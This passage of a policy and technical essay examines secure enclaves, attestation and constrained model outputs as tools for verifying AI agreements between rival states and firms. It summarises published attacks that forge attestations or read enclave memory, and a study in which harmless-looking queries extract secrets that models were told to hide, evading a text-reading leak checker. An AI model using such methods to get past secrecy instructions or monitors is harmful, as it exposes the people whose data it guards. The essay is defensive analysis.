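# Secure confidential AI use as a means of cooperation between rivals on advanced AI risk

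## Why secrecy stands in the way of cooperation on AI risk

Secure confidential AI use lets parties who distrust each other run an AI model on secret material, under conditions each can check, without revealing anything except an agreed answer. Researchers have proposed it as a way to help rival governments and rival AI companies limit dangers they share. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) includes among these dangers the spread of weapons-related abilities to terrorists, large accidents, and arms races expensive enough to make war more likely. Rivals can write rules against these dangers, but a state that limits its own AI will usually want to know that the other state is doing the same, and the best evidence of that is also what each side most wants to hide.

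A model is a very large file of numbers called weights. A developer trains the model by running a program that processes large amounts of text or other data and adjusts the weights until the model performs well. Using the finished model to do work is called inference. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without the expense of training it. A competitor could learn from the training code how to build the next model. Records of inference contain users' data, and a state's records may also reveal how its army and intelligence services use AI.

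### A test that neither side can show the other

Suppose States A and B agree not to deploy any model that fails a biological weapons test. The test is a set of questions, and a model fails if its answers would be of real use to someone making such a weapon. A has a new model and must convince B that it passes. A is called the prover, the party that must show it is keeping the agreement, and B is called the verifier, the party that wants the evidence. When B has a new model, the roles swap.

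A will not hand over its weights or its users' data. B also has secrets, though these are easier to overlook. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, gives two reasons why a verifier may need to hide its test. Questions that test a model's knowledge of biological weapons may themselves contain dangerous information, and a prover who has seen the questions can "teach to the test", producing a model that passes but violates the purpose of the rule.

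B could put its questions to A's model from outside, as independent testers mostly do today. But A would then see the questions, and B could not tell whether the model that answered was the one A's ministries and companies actually use. Ordinary cryptography helps B check which model it is. A hash is a short string computed from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one number in the file gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the file. A can therefore give B the hash of its weights without revealing them. If A later swaps in another model, the hashes no longer match. Cryptographers call this a commitment. It fixes which model A is talking about but does not show B how that model behaves, so someone or something still has to run the secret questions against the secret weights.

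How much evidence B needs depends on how A would cheat. Harack, Trager and colleagues assume a covert adversary, a party that will break the rules if, and only if, it can get away with it. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), writes that cheating is deterred when the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. B therefore does not have to inspect every run. If A runs a forbidden model 300 times and each run has a one per cent chance of drawing an inspection that would expose it, the chance that B misses all of them is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about five per cent. But Cankaya warns that a mismatched hash may come from cheating or from a faulty memory chip, and that the threat of detection deters much less if a cheat can plausibly blame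 the hardware.

### Transparency against security

Political scientists have long studied how access that reassures an adversary may also show that adversary where to strike in a later war. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, takes this formulation from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, and Harack, Trager and colleagues call the problem the transparency-security trade-off. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared that what they learned about his security apparatus would reach foreign powers that wanted to overthrow him. One main reason the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol is that effective inspectors would have needed access to civilian biotechnology companies, including their trade secrets. In 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, but Washington asked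 for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

The severity of the trade-off depends on how sensitive the information is, how much of it the other side's spies already have and, most importantly for this subject, how much a check reveals beyond the point at issue. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out that a check revealing only compliance might involve no trade-off. Hardly any historical method came close to that.

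AI makes it harder to inspect a site without exposing secrets, because the same data centre may serve commercial products, permitted research and military programmes. Daley notes that to confirm a training run stayed under an agreed size, a verifier might want to see the stock of chips, how they are connected, how busy they are and the network traffic. This information could also reveal how fast the state can mobilise computing power and how a leading laboratory organises its work. He describes a loop in which the prover restricts access for fear of spying, and the verifier, left in doubt, asks for more. Companies face a similar risk, since a competitor may pick up the insight on which their lead depends. Even joint work on verification tools carries some risk. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that such tools could uncover unknown properties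 of a model and so advance a rival's capabilities.

The claim A has to prove is also a negative one. A state can show that its model has an ability by demonstrating it, but showing that the model lacks an ability takes a good deal of evidence of different kinds, and each piece could reveal secrets.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) draws a more hopeful lesson from history. It considers a treaty that sets rules for very large computations and checks them through mechanisms in the chips, such as a tamper-evident log of activity. It argues that the foreseeable difficulties of such a treaty, including secrecy, are mostly ones that nuclear arms control overcame. The comparison seems fair for that treaty, because the verifier mainly needs to know how much computing took place. It applies less well to States A and B, because what B wants to know about A's model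 is closer to the contents of a warhead than to the number of missiles. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, recall that Soviet and Russian agreements with the United States concentrated on missiles and bombers rather than warheads, partly because direct checks on a warhead risked exposing its design.

### Why an inspector is not enough

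Human inspectors did much of the verification in the past. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes thirty American inspectors who lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements, similar inspections could begin at data centres almost immediately, with inspectors counting chips, looking for tampering and setting up cameras.

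That would work for chips, as it did for missiles, but it would not answer B's question about biological weapons. An inspector with enough access to judge A's model would learn A's secrets, even if he were a neutral third party. He may then talk, take a bribe, or move to another job. The people qualified to inspect are also the ones the industry would most like to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the international nuclear and chemical weapons agencies at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at the leading AI companies. Harack, Trager and colleagues regard checks that rely on people as quick to set up and useful alongside other checks, but too insecure and unreliable to be the only basis for an agreement.

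Late in the Cold War, Cesar Sastre of Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States imagined an impartial expert whom a host country allows to search a vehicle for hidden warheads (*CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology*, 1988). The expert may tell his colleagues only whether he found contraband, and his memory is then reliably erased. Both the host and the inspecting country ought to accept such an inspector, but he cannot exist, so Sastre proposed a machine to do his job. The proposal for AI has the same logic. Harack observes that the parties can read every byte of a program and design it to keep and transmit nothing beyond what the task requires, and that no one can give such guarantees about a human being.

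### Three uses for a confidential model

An AI model in place of Sastre's machine could do much more than detect contraband. Three of its possible jobs matter here, and each puts different secrets at risk.

In the simplest case, one party privately uses a model that a rival owns. A government might want a foreign company's model to find faults in its own defences without revealing them to the company. This requires confidential inference, which means running the model so that the operator of the computer can read neither the user's data nor the model's weights. The security research group Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic treat protecting the data and protecting the model as separate aspects of confidential inference. The answers go back only to the user, so they can be as long and detailed as the user likes. The owner worries about theft of the weights and about what the user will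 do with the help.

A model can also inspect one party's secrets on behalf of another. The agreement between A and B calls for such an inspection, although a simple test may need only a fixed program to ask the questions and grade the answers. An AI inspector becomes useful when there is a lot of evidence or applying the rule takes judgment. In this kind of inspection, the rival does receive the result, and the parties will want it to be short.

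Friendly organizations have already tried something close to this inspection. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports a trial by the nonprofit OpenMined with Anthropic and the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic put a model into a secure enclave, a part of a computer that shields its contents from the machine's owner, and the institute added questions and answers about biology. Anthropic could read the code that fed the questions to the model but not the questions, and the institute never had the model's weights. Once set up, the evaluation took under two hours. The model was GPT-2, and both it and the questions were already public, so the trial tested the procedure but did not show that the enclave would hold against a determined intelligence service. Harack thinks the method could already be used at scale for commercial models,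 but that it might be foolhardy to rely on today's versions if the United States or China tried hard to break them.

The third job is for a model to read both parties' secrets and find or settle a deal. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* suggests that secure AI systems could act as trusted intermediaries for information that is now too sensitive to share in negotiations. Two companies might each submit an account of a dangerous flaw in their models and learn only whether they had found the same one. An isolated computer used this way is called a trusted model environment. The terms of a settlement are longer than a verdict, and terms that closely fit both sides' secrets will tend to reveal something about them. This is a problem for bargaining theory as much as for engineering.

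### Thirty years of nuclear information barriers

No hostile states have yet run any of these arrangements with AI, but they have tried to build a much simpler one for inspecting nuclear warheads. A warhead gives off gamma rays, and their spectrum, a count of the rays at each energy, is good evidence that the warhead is real. The spectrum also gives inspectors good evidence of what the warhead contains and how it is built. An information barrier is a device that takes in the spectrum and shows the inspectors only a yes or a no.

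Sastre's CIVET, short for Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology, was one of the earliest. It used a cheap, nearly obsolete computer with no hard disk, so that its measurements would be erased when the power went off. Each measurement took a fixed time, because variations might have revealed something about the object to an observer. The host country kept the equipment before the inspection and could take it apart to look for hidden transmitters. Afterwards the visiting country took it home and could take it apart to look for tricks that would produce a false result. Sastre chose this order because the two sides stood to lose different things. Miscounting a few warheads for a few days would do the visitors little harm, whereas the loss of a design secret is immediate and permanent. The same is true of a model's weights, so B's fear of getting caught can only partly reassure A.

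Brookhaven built a prototype in the early 1990s with a germanium detector and a custom circuit board, and the United States used it on warheads and components in exercises. A Russian team then studied the design. A joint paper, *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001), examines each part of such a system for ways to cheat. Memory chips might be disguised as capacitors, a concealed battery might power a transmitter, or the software might give a false answer when it detected a secret trigger, such as a radioactive label on the object.

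Sandia National Laboratories used a different approach in TRIS, the Trusted Radiation Identification System, in 2000 and 2001. It compared each object's spectrum with a stored template from a reference item. *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (Seager, 2007) describes two processors in a welded steel case. The "red" processor analysed the classified spectrum, while the "black" one ran the keypad and display and received only unclassified messages. In TRADS, the sister device, inspectors could check the built-in software by comparing its hash with one from an identical machine known to be sound. Seager conceded that gaining the inspectors' confidence was the harder half of the problem, since future treaties would probably have them rely on equipment supplied by the host.

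Neither device won acceptance, nor did their successors. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, concluded that almost thirty years of work had produced no viable system. A host must be willing to let the device measure a classified object, and an inspector must have high confidence in the result, which may mean examining the device afterwards. No device had met both conditions at once. A host does not want to hand over a machine that has just measured a secret object unless it is certain that the machine retains no secret information, and it is very hard to be certain of that with electronics. As Kowitt and colleagues put it, a barrier shifts the challenge from the warhead to the barrier. The prototypes added to the difficulty by relying on commercial processors and software, in one case Windows XP,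 whose inner workings neither government could fully inspect.

The most promising responses use older or simpler technology. Kütt and Glaser built a working barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer of the early 1980s whose processor has about 4,200 transistors. They reasoned that nobody in the 1970s would have hidden a flaw in the processor for use against a device not yet invented. Kowitt and colleagues used no digital electronics. Their barrier has about 500 resistors, transistors and other parts large enough to X-ray one by one, and the raw signal from the detector reaches only 15 of them. They acknowledge that someone could still substitute a malicious part at the factory or in transit, and they leave the rules for certifying the parts to negotiators.

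A useful AI model needs chips with billions of transistors, so it can't run on an Apple IIe or a device soldered together from 500 parts. Cankaya notes that researchers have shown how to sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, without changing the visible layout. He advises against trying to build an AI processor that two rival states would both trust, and recommends that each state check the other's results on machines it trusts.

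## Running a model so that its host cannot read the data

Cloud companies already rent out processors that can run a program without letting the machine's owner read its data. A typical customer is a bank or hospital that wants to use someone else's computers without exposing its records. A rival state would need much more from the same chips, including protection that their makers do not promise.

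Ordinary encryption protects an AI model's weights and a user's prompt on a disk or in transit, but both must be decrypted for the model to run, and whoever runs the computer can then normally read them. A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a part of a processor that keeps code and data encrypted or isolated from the rest of the machine and its owner while the code runs. As RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains, the processor encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only for a calculation. Intel sells this protection as SGX and TDX, and AMD as SEV-SNP. Nvidia has extended it to the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the arithmetic in AI.

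### One query from start to finish

Suppose a ministry in State B wants to use a model owned by a company in State A to look for faults in the software that runs B's power grid. Another firm, the host, owns the computers that run the model. The ministry wants neither firm to read its software, and the company wants neither the ministry nor the host to copy its weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design for this situation, in which each party assumes that the other two might try to steal from it.

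Before any query, the company encrypts the weights and stores the file where the host can access it. A separate key service holds the decryption key. The host then starts the enclave program, which only loads and runs a model. The hardware computes a hash of the program as it loads.

The next step is remote attestation. The ministry sends the enclave a random number and gets back a signed statement that contains the number, the hash and a public key that the enclave has just created. Anyone can encrypt a message with that key, but only the enclave can decrypt it.

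The company's key service carries out the same check. If the check passes, the service encrypts the key that decrypts the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it to the enclave. The host relays the message but cannot decrypt it. The enclave recovers the key and decrypts the weights.

The ministry encrypts its prompt in the same way. Inside the enclave, the main processor decrypts the prompt, then encrypts it again before sending it to the GPU, which has its own enclave and attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a server with eight GPUs in which the links between GPUs are also encrypted, and says that data in the GPU's memory are encrypted too. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) says instead that this memory is unencrypted and protected by a firewall, which fits its finding that calculations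 inside the GPU run at almost full speed.

The model writes its answer, the enclave encrypts it, and only the ministry can decrypt it. The program should then erase the prompt, the answer and any intermediate results. The hardware does not control what the program keeps, so the ministry has to read the program beforehand and confirm that it saves and logs nothing.

### What the signature proves

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the attestation as a short formula:

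signature = Sign(Hash(code), nonce)

The hash exposes a host that runs an altered program, such as one that copies the prompt. The nonce, the ministry's random number, prevents the host from recording a valid attestation and replaying it later while running a different program.

Sign stands for a digital signature made with a secret key that the chip is supposed never to reveal. The ministry checks the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate from the chip maker confirms that this key belongs to a genuine chip. If the hardware did not sign the statement, the host could forge it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also include the enclave's public key in the signed statement, so the host cannot substitute its own key and read whatever the ministry encrypts with it.

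A valid signature therefore shows that a particular program started on a chip that the maker has certified. It does not show that the program is harmless. A bug may let an attacker take control of the program after it has started, without changing the hash. The measurement can also be incomplete. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) mentions an earlier attack in which a malicious host inserted code through configuration tables that the measurement left out. On Nvidia's B300 servers, Yin and Wang found that a customer could not yet check the software that manages the network between the GPUs, or the routes that software had set.

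The basic formula also doesn't identify which model is running. The program is a general-purpose loader and the weights arrive later, so the hash is the same for any model. This may not matter to the ministry, but in the biological weapons test between States A and B, B has to know that the model being tested is the one A has deployed. The enclave would have to hash the weights as well and include the result in the signed statement, so that B could compare it with A's earlier commitment. Duddu and He build additional attestations that let each party check what the enclave did with that party's data and queries.

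The signature also leaves out where the chip is and what anyone has attached to the machine around it.

### Who builds the program and who holds the keys

A hash is useful to the ministry only if the ministry knows what the hashed program does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party whose secrets pass through the enclave to be able to read the source code. The company loses nothing by sharing the code, because the loader contains no secrets of its own.

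Reading the source code is not enough, because whoever compiles it into the file that the machine runs could add something. The best remedy is a reproducible build, a process that always produces exactly the same file from the same source. The ministry, the company and the host each build the program separately and compare the results. Every stage must be reproducible, including the final packaging. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise limiting the program to the few outside libraries it needs, since any library may contain a flaw.

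The key that decrypts the weights needs just as much care. The company could keep it in the cloud provider's own key service, which is convenient, but then the provider or a thief who took over the company's administrator account could release it. Running a key service on the company's own machine avoids that, but the company then has to guard the machine and write software that checks attestations correctly. The company could also keep the key permanently inside the enclave. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five security levels for model weights. The top two are intended to withstand state-sponsored thieves and effectively require this third arrangement.

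When someone discovers a flaw in a version of the enclave program, the key service must stop accepting that version's hash. Otherwise a thief can start the old version, which still produces a valid attestation, and use the flaw to get the weights out. A thief may also copy the encrypted weights today and wait for someone to break the encryption.

Apple, Meta and Google already run similar services for the public. Apple publishes the software images of its Private Cloud Compute servers, and an iPhone sends a request only to a server whose attested software appears in Apple's public log. Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI features in WhatsApp, runs on AMD and Nvidia hardware and uses a log of software hashes kept by an outside company. When Google launched Private AI Compute in 2025, outsiders could read a technical description of it and a review that Google had commissioned from the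 security firm NCC Group. In June 2026, TikTok's engineers described a service called Private Verifiable Compute. According to *Private AI* (Sun and Guzzo, 2026), it should let users send sensitive data to a large model in the cloud without anyone, including the provider, being able to see the data.

These services protect well against a curious employee or a hacker, but they would protect the ministry less well because Apple and Google design the chips, write the software and run the data centers. A user who suspects the company itself can check the published code but has to take the hardware on trust.

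### The cost of enclaves and of the alternatives

Enclaves need not slow a model down much. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same server with Nvidia's protection on and off. With well-configured software, the protection reduced throughput, the amount of text the server produces in a given time, by about 1 to 3 per cent. With standard software, the loss was 30 to 40 per cent in some set-ups. For training, it was 10 to 13 per cent. They measured only speed and assumed the protection was secure.

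Yin and Wang got less favourable results on the slightly different B300, with losses of 13 to 27 per cent, though many of their figures come from single runs. Both papers come from companies in the confidential computing business. Both find that the GPU calculates as fast as before, that the loss comes from slower encrypted traffic into and out of it, and that better software recovers most of that loss. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, changing a single setting closed 57 per cent of the gap. Even a loss of a quarter would be unlikely to deter a government that wanted the protection.

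Cryptography can hide data without any special hardware, but running a model this way is far slower. In secure multiparty computation, several computers each hold a random-looking share of the data and compute on the shares together, and none can see the data unless enough of them collude. In homomorphic encryption, one computer works directly on encrypted data and returns an encrypted answer. Duddu and He report that cryptographic methods of private inference take hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of a word). PUMA, a multiparty system from 2023, needed about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters (weights). At that rate, an answer of 300 tokens, or a few short paragraphs, would take 25 hours. Asad and Grunseid's server, with its protection switched on, ran a model with 229 billion parameters and generated over 170 tokens a second for a single user. That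 is tens of thousands of times faster than PUMA, though the comparison is rough because the hardware was quite different.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes integrity, the assurance that the right program ran on the right input, from confidentiality. A zero-knowledge proof of inference provides integrity, but it does not hide the input from the host. State A could prove to State B that the model it had committed to gave a certain answer, without revealing anything else about the weights. But A would run the model on its own machines, so it would see B's secret questions.

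These proofs are also slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the extra computation at a thousandfold or more. It reports that one system takes around 15 minutes to prove a single inference by a model of up to 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a hundred test questions would take about a day. That could be acceptable for a treaty inspection, but proofs would take longer for the largest models, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

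Anchuri and colleagues propose a method that needs much less computation and takes milliseconds. The server commits to all the intermediate numbers in its calculation, then reveals a few that the user picks at random by tracing a path from the output back to the input. If the server used a substantially different model, the revealed numbers will probably not fit the weights of the promised one. In tests on an image classifier and on the language model Llama-2-7B, several natural ways of faking the numbers failed. The method gives less assurance than a full proof, and revealing the numbers gives away some information about the model. It is well suited to use against a covert adversary, because every further query is another chance to catch him.

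For hiding both the prompt and the weights of a large model at a usable speed, that leaves the enclave.

### Attacks by whoever holds the machine

In 2025 university researchers published three enclave attacks that require physical access to the server. Each used cheap equipment, including a small device fitted to the server's memory.

The first, Battering RAM, came from Belgium's KU Leuven and British partners. KU Leuven said it had used a device costing less than 50 euros to extract sensitive information from highly protected cloud servers. SecurityWeek reported that the attack worked against both Intel and AMD, and that the same researchers had broken AMD's protection a year earlier with $10 of equipment.

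In the WireTap attack, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used second-hand electronics costing less than $1,000 to obtain the secret key that an Intel SGX machine uses to sign its attestations, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* says they had the key within 45 minutes.

Later that year, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), from the same universities, extended the method to servers with newer memory in *TEE.fail*. They again spent less than $1,000, although earlier work had estimated that such a set-up would cost around $170,000. They took an attestation key from an Intel machine that had passed every check as fully trusted and up to date. With it, they could sign a statement that any program was running in an enclave, on any computer. They also presented an Nvidia attestation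 from one computer as if it came from another, and passed Nvidia's check while running GPU work with no protection. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that TEE.fail takes three minutes and that the attacker must also control the core of the operating system. That requirement is a real obstacle for a thief who breaks into a data centre, but not for the machine's owner, who already controls the operating system.

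The host could show the ministry in State B a flawless attestation and still read everything the ministry sent. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated a similar attack on BuilderNet, a system used with the Ethereum cryptocurrency, where a dishonest operator could steal secrets and profit from them without being detected. The risk of being caught would therefore do little to deter a covert adversary in that position.

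*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both TEE.fail and Battering RAM to a weakness in how current server chips encrypt memory. The same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted text, so an observer can recognise repetitions. Intel's older enclaves for personal computers avoided this, but Intel discontinued them, partly because the method was slow. The server version had to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not repair existing processors with an update, and *TEE Anchor* considers it unrealistic for now to wait for a robust hardware fix.

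The chip makers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel said that WireTap and Battering RAM fell outside the protection its memory encryption offers, and that it would not list them in the public catalogue of security flaws. It added that an integrity feature in newer processors gives some further protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) left that position unchanged. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the Leuven group much the same answer. Nvidia also excludes physical attacks, according to Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025). AMD did release fixes for a different physical attack in December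 2025, though its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* maintains that this attack was also out of scope.

This position is reasonable for most customers. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud company worries about hackers and dishonest employees, and relies on the company to secure the building. Marketing has sometimes claimed more. RAND's guide, for example, repeats one firm's claim that enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access, which the 2025 attacks disprove. The guide is also hard to reconcile with RAND's own standard for protecting weights, whose top two levels call for enclaves that resist physical attack. The main products on sale do not meet that requirement, by their makers' own account. Pattern Labs (now Irregular) explains that these levels are for models with dangerous capabilities, whose theft would do the most harm.

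Users can reduce the danger by accepting attestations only from particular chips known to be in a guarded building. Chuang and colleagues report that several cryptocurrency projects are introducing lists of accepted chips, and Intel says that a platform's owner can use certificates to show which machines it controls. But someone then has to vouch for the building. The cloud company can do this if the user trusts it, but rivals would have to agree on who guards the building.

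### Attacks through software

In 2026, Shen and Qin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences published an attack on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP. Locks and guards would not have stopped the attack, because it uses only software.

Each of these chips has a secret number, the root seed, fixed in its hardware. The chip makes its signing keys by hashing the seed repeatedly, more times for older versions of its firmware (the built-in software that runs the chip's security processor) than for newer ones. AMD designed it this way so that a break in old firmware would not compromise newer versions. Since nobody can run a hash backwards, someone who steals an old version's key cannot work out a newer one. But anyone who has the seed can calculate every key. Shen and Qin extracted the seed, which allowed them to forge valid attestations for any firmware version,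 including versions without the flaw they had used.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first step of the attack as an old problem that the company fixed in 2021. When Shen and Qin reported the second step, AMD replied that it saw no need for action, because the attack depended on the first. But a dishonest host can still reinstall the old firmware, take the seed and then claim to be running the new version, so AMD's answer may be enough only for an honest owner who keeps the firmware up to date. AMD had designed its keys to prevent that deception. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so a buyer of newer AMD processors has less to fear from it.

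Software on the host can also observe an enclave from outside. By 2026, researchers had developed TDXRay, a set of tools that records which parts of memory a machine protected by Intel's TDX is using. These patterns can reveal something about the data even while it stays encrypted, in addition to anything the model's answers reveal. In a document also titled *TDXRay*, AMD says the techniques are already known and out of scope for its own products, and advises programmers to write code whose behaviour does not depend on secrets.

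### Why a shared chip maker may satisfy companies but not states

Even an unbreakable enclave would require trust in the company that made it. Duddu and He say that their parties trust the hardware manufacturer, and therefore any attestation signed with its key, which makes the manufacturer the root of trust. If it certified a fake chip, or lost control of the key it uses to certify chips, the ministry's checks would all succeed without showing that the chip was genuine. The manufacturer could also hide a backdoor in the design. Shen and Qin describe AMD's security processor and the hardware around it as proprietary black boxes, and they had to reverse-engineer the firmware to find out how the seed was protected. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that someone could tamper with the hardware on its way to the data centre.

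Two AI companies in the United States could probably accept this. Both may be customers of Nvidia, which would gain little by helping one spy on the other and could lose the business of both. Either company could sue if it were spied on. They could also rent servers from a third company that has no stake in their rivalry and guards its own building. The American government might be able to force Nvidia to cooperate with it, but both companies are already subject to that government's laws.

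China has none of these assurances. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies, and the US government could order or persuade one of them to sign a false certificate, or plant an agent inside it. China could not detect this from the attestation, because the signature would be genuine. The company would not have to take part, because American intelligence might find a flaw like the Milan one that Shen and Qin reported to AMD, and keep it secret.

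Washington would have more confidence in the chip but would still worry about its location. If the machine were in China, the Chinese state would have the same physical access that university researchers exploited for less than $1,000, with far more money and as much time as it liked. Moving the machine to the United States would give Washington the same opportunity. A Chinese chip with a Chinese root of trust would make Washington, rather than Beijing, suspicious of the manufacturer, and would not solve the problem of location.

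A data centre in a neutral country would solve part of the location problem if both sides could watch the guards, but the chips would still come from one side or the other. Requiring two attestations, one from an American chip and one from a Chinese chip, would not be enough either. The weights and the prompt have to be readable on some chip while the model runs, and anyone who had compromised that chip could read them.

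## Limiting what the model's answers reveal

Suppose States A and B had a computer that neither could tamper with, and used it to run a model that reads A's secret files and answers B's questions. B could not read the files directly, but if it asked for a summary of A's training code and the model wrote one, B would learn A's secret even though the hardware had worked as intended.

Telling the model to keep a secret is not enough, because its answers to other questions can still reveal it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a random number and told them never to reveal it. All eight refused direct requests for the number. The researchers then made harmless requests, such as asking for a list of four-digit numbers, and trained a small model to guess the secret from the replies. It identified every two-digit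 secret they tested on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82 per cent of the four-digit secrets on Opus.

The likely cause is that the models avoided writing the protected number, which made its absence noticeable. Stronger warnings could make this worse. The attack did no better than chance when Opus had a terse instruction, but it got 64 per cent of the digits right when the instruction was long and emphatic.

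A second model that checks each reply for leaks will tend to miss this kind of leak, because the replies never mention the secret. In another test, the secrets were facts about a user, such as a health condition, and the attacker had to work out which facts the model had been given. A judge that only read the text did barely better than guessing. It flagged a fact 6 percentage points more often when the fact was present than when it was absent. For a decoder trained on that particular model, the gap was 32 points.

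The attack extracted nothing measurable from two of the eight models once the secret had four digits, and almost nothing from any of them when requests were open-ended. The attacker also needs plenty of practice on the same model, but B would have that with any model both sides had examined and agreed to use.

### Agreeing on the model, the question and the form of the answer

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind proposed controlling the answers as strictly as the hardware in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025). They call the arrangement a Trusted Capable Model Environment. Their simplest example is a classic cryptography puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. The millionaires agree on a model, such as Google's Gemma, and on a prompt that tells it to write "first" if the first number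 is larger and "second" otherwise. They also agree that each input must be a 32-bit whole number and that the only permitted outputs are those two words. A separate program can enforce the output rule, so even a badly malfunctioning model could not write out either fortune.

The environment also has to be stateless, meaning the model keeps nothing from one use to the next. Otherwise a number that one millionaire typed might appear in a later answer to somebody else. Shumailov and colleagues suggest resetting the machine after each computation or using hardware that cannot store anything. They note that Nvidia's H100 and H200 processors have no built-in way to guarantee statelessness, so the operator might have to switch them off and on again.

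Information flow control sets fixed rules for which data can reach the model and where its output can go. Every party must be able to check that the machine follows these rules and runs the agreed model with the agreed prompt. In an extreme version, engineers would build the model into a chip, X-ray the chip to compare it with its blueprints, and run it inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals. The chip would lose its memory when the power went off, and it could answer only with a number from 1 to 10.

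Secure multiparty computation has the same aim. Several parties hold private inputs x₁ to xₙ and want to learn y = F(x₁, …, xₙ) and nothing else about one another's inputs. The cryptographic method requires writing F as a circuit, a series of elementary logical steps, and larger circuits take more computation. If two companies want to count the age groups that both sell to, the circuit is small, and cryptography probably takes less computation than running a language model. But nobody can write a circuit that decides whether two research groups are pursuing the same idea or, to use an example from Bruce Schneier's *AIs as Trusted Third Parties* (2025), which of two business plans is the riskier investment. A model can attempt either question, and the computation it needs depends mainly on how much it has to read.

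The parties give up the provable security of multiparty computation, which rests on mathematical assumptions and sometimes also on the assumption that the participants do not collude. Shumailov and colleagues describe their own guarantees as heuristic because these depend on how well the model and its environment behave. Better engineering would not remove this difference entirely, since a question in ordinary language has no exact F against which anyone could prove the answer correct.

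Their own experiment shows how far a model could fall short. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash a thousand small networks of points, each point in one of three colours, and asked whether any two connected points shared a colour. It was right 35 per cent of the time and recognised only 14 per cent of the valid colourings. Models have improved a lot since then, but even this one wrote a correct program for the check more often than it answered correctly itself. When a question has an exact answer, the parties should probably use an ordinary program and keep the model for matters of judgement.

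The weakness mostly affects whether an answer is correct. Limiting how much the answer reveals is easier, because a very simple program can check that the output is one of two permitted words without anyone having to trust the model.

### The first working version

Schneier called the idea "mostly science fiction" in March 2025. In 2026 Duddu and He built a version of it with three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each running in an enclave on a single Nvidia H100. Their models reply in free text rather than choosing from a short list of answers, and the system tries to keep sensitive details out of the replies. The three tasks were answering questions about a party's private document, finding the categories that several private collections had in common, and answering questions from a private database.

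Before anyone used the models, Duddu and He trained each one against an artificial attacker. The attacker altered the numbers inside the model as it worked, within a set limit, to make it reveal a protected name or date. The training adjusted the model until even the most damaging alteration was unlikely to produce the secret. It also penalised drift from the model's original behaviour, to keep the model useful. Once the model was in use, a separate model, Qwen3-8B, checked each answer for leaks, including paraphrased ones. Clean answers went out unchanged, and Qwen rewrote the others without the sensitive part.

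Duddu and He tested these defences by attacking the models with queries they had optimised to extract the secrets. The table shows their results for questions about a document. Leaks include paraphrases and coded answers. The answer score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely replies to normal questions matched the correct answers, and the last column gives accuracy on two standard multiple-choice tests.

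| Model | Leaks under attack, no defence | After training | With checking and rewriting too | Answer score, before and after | General tests, before and after |
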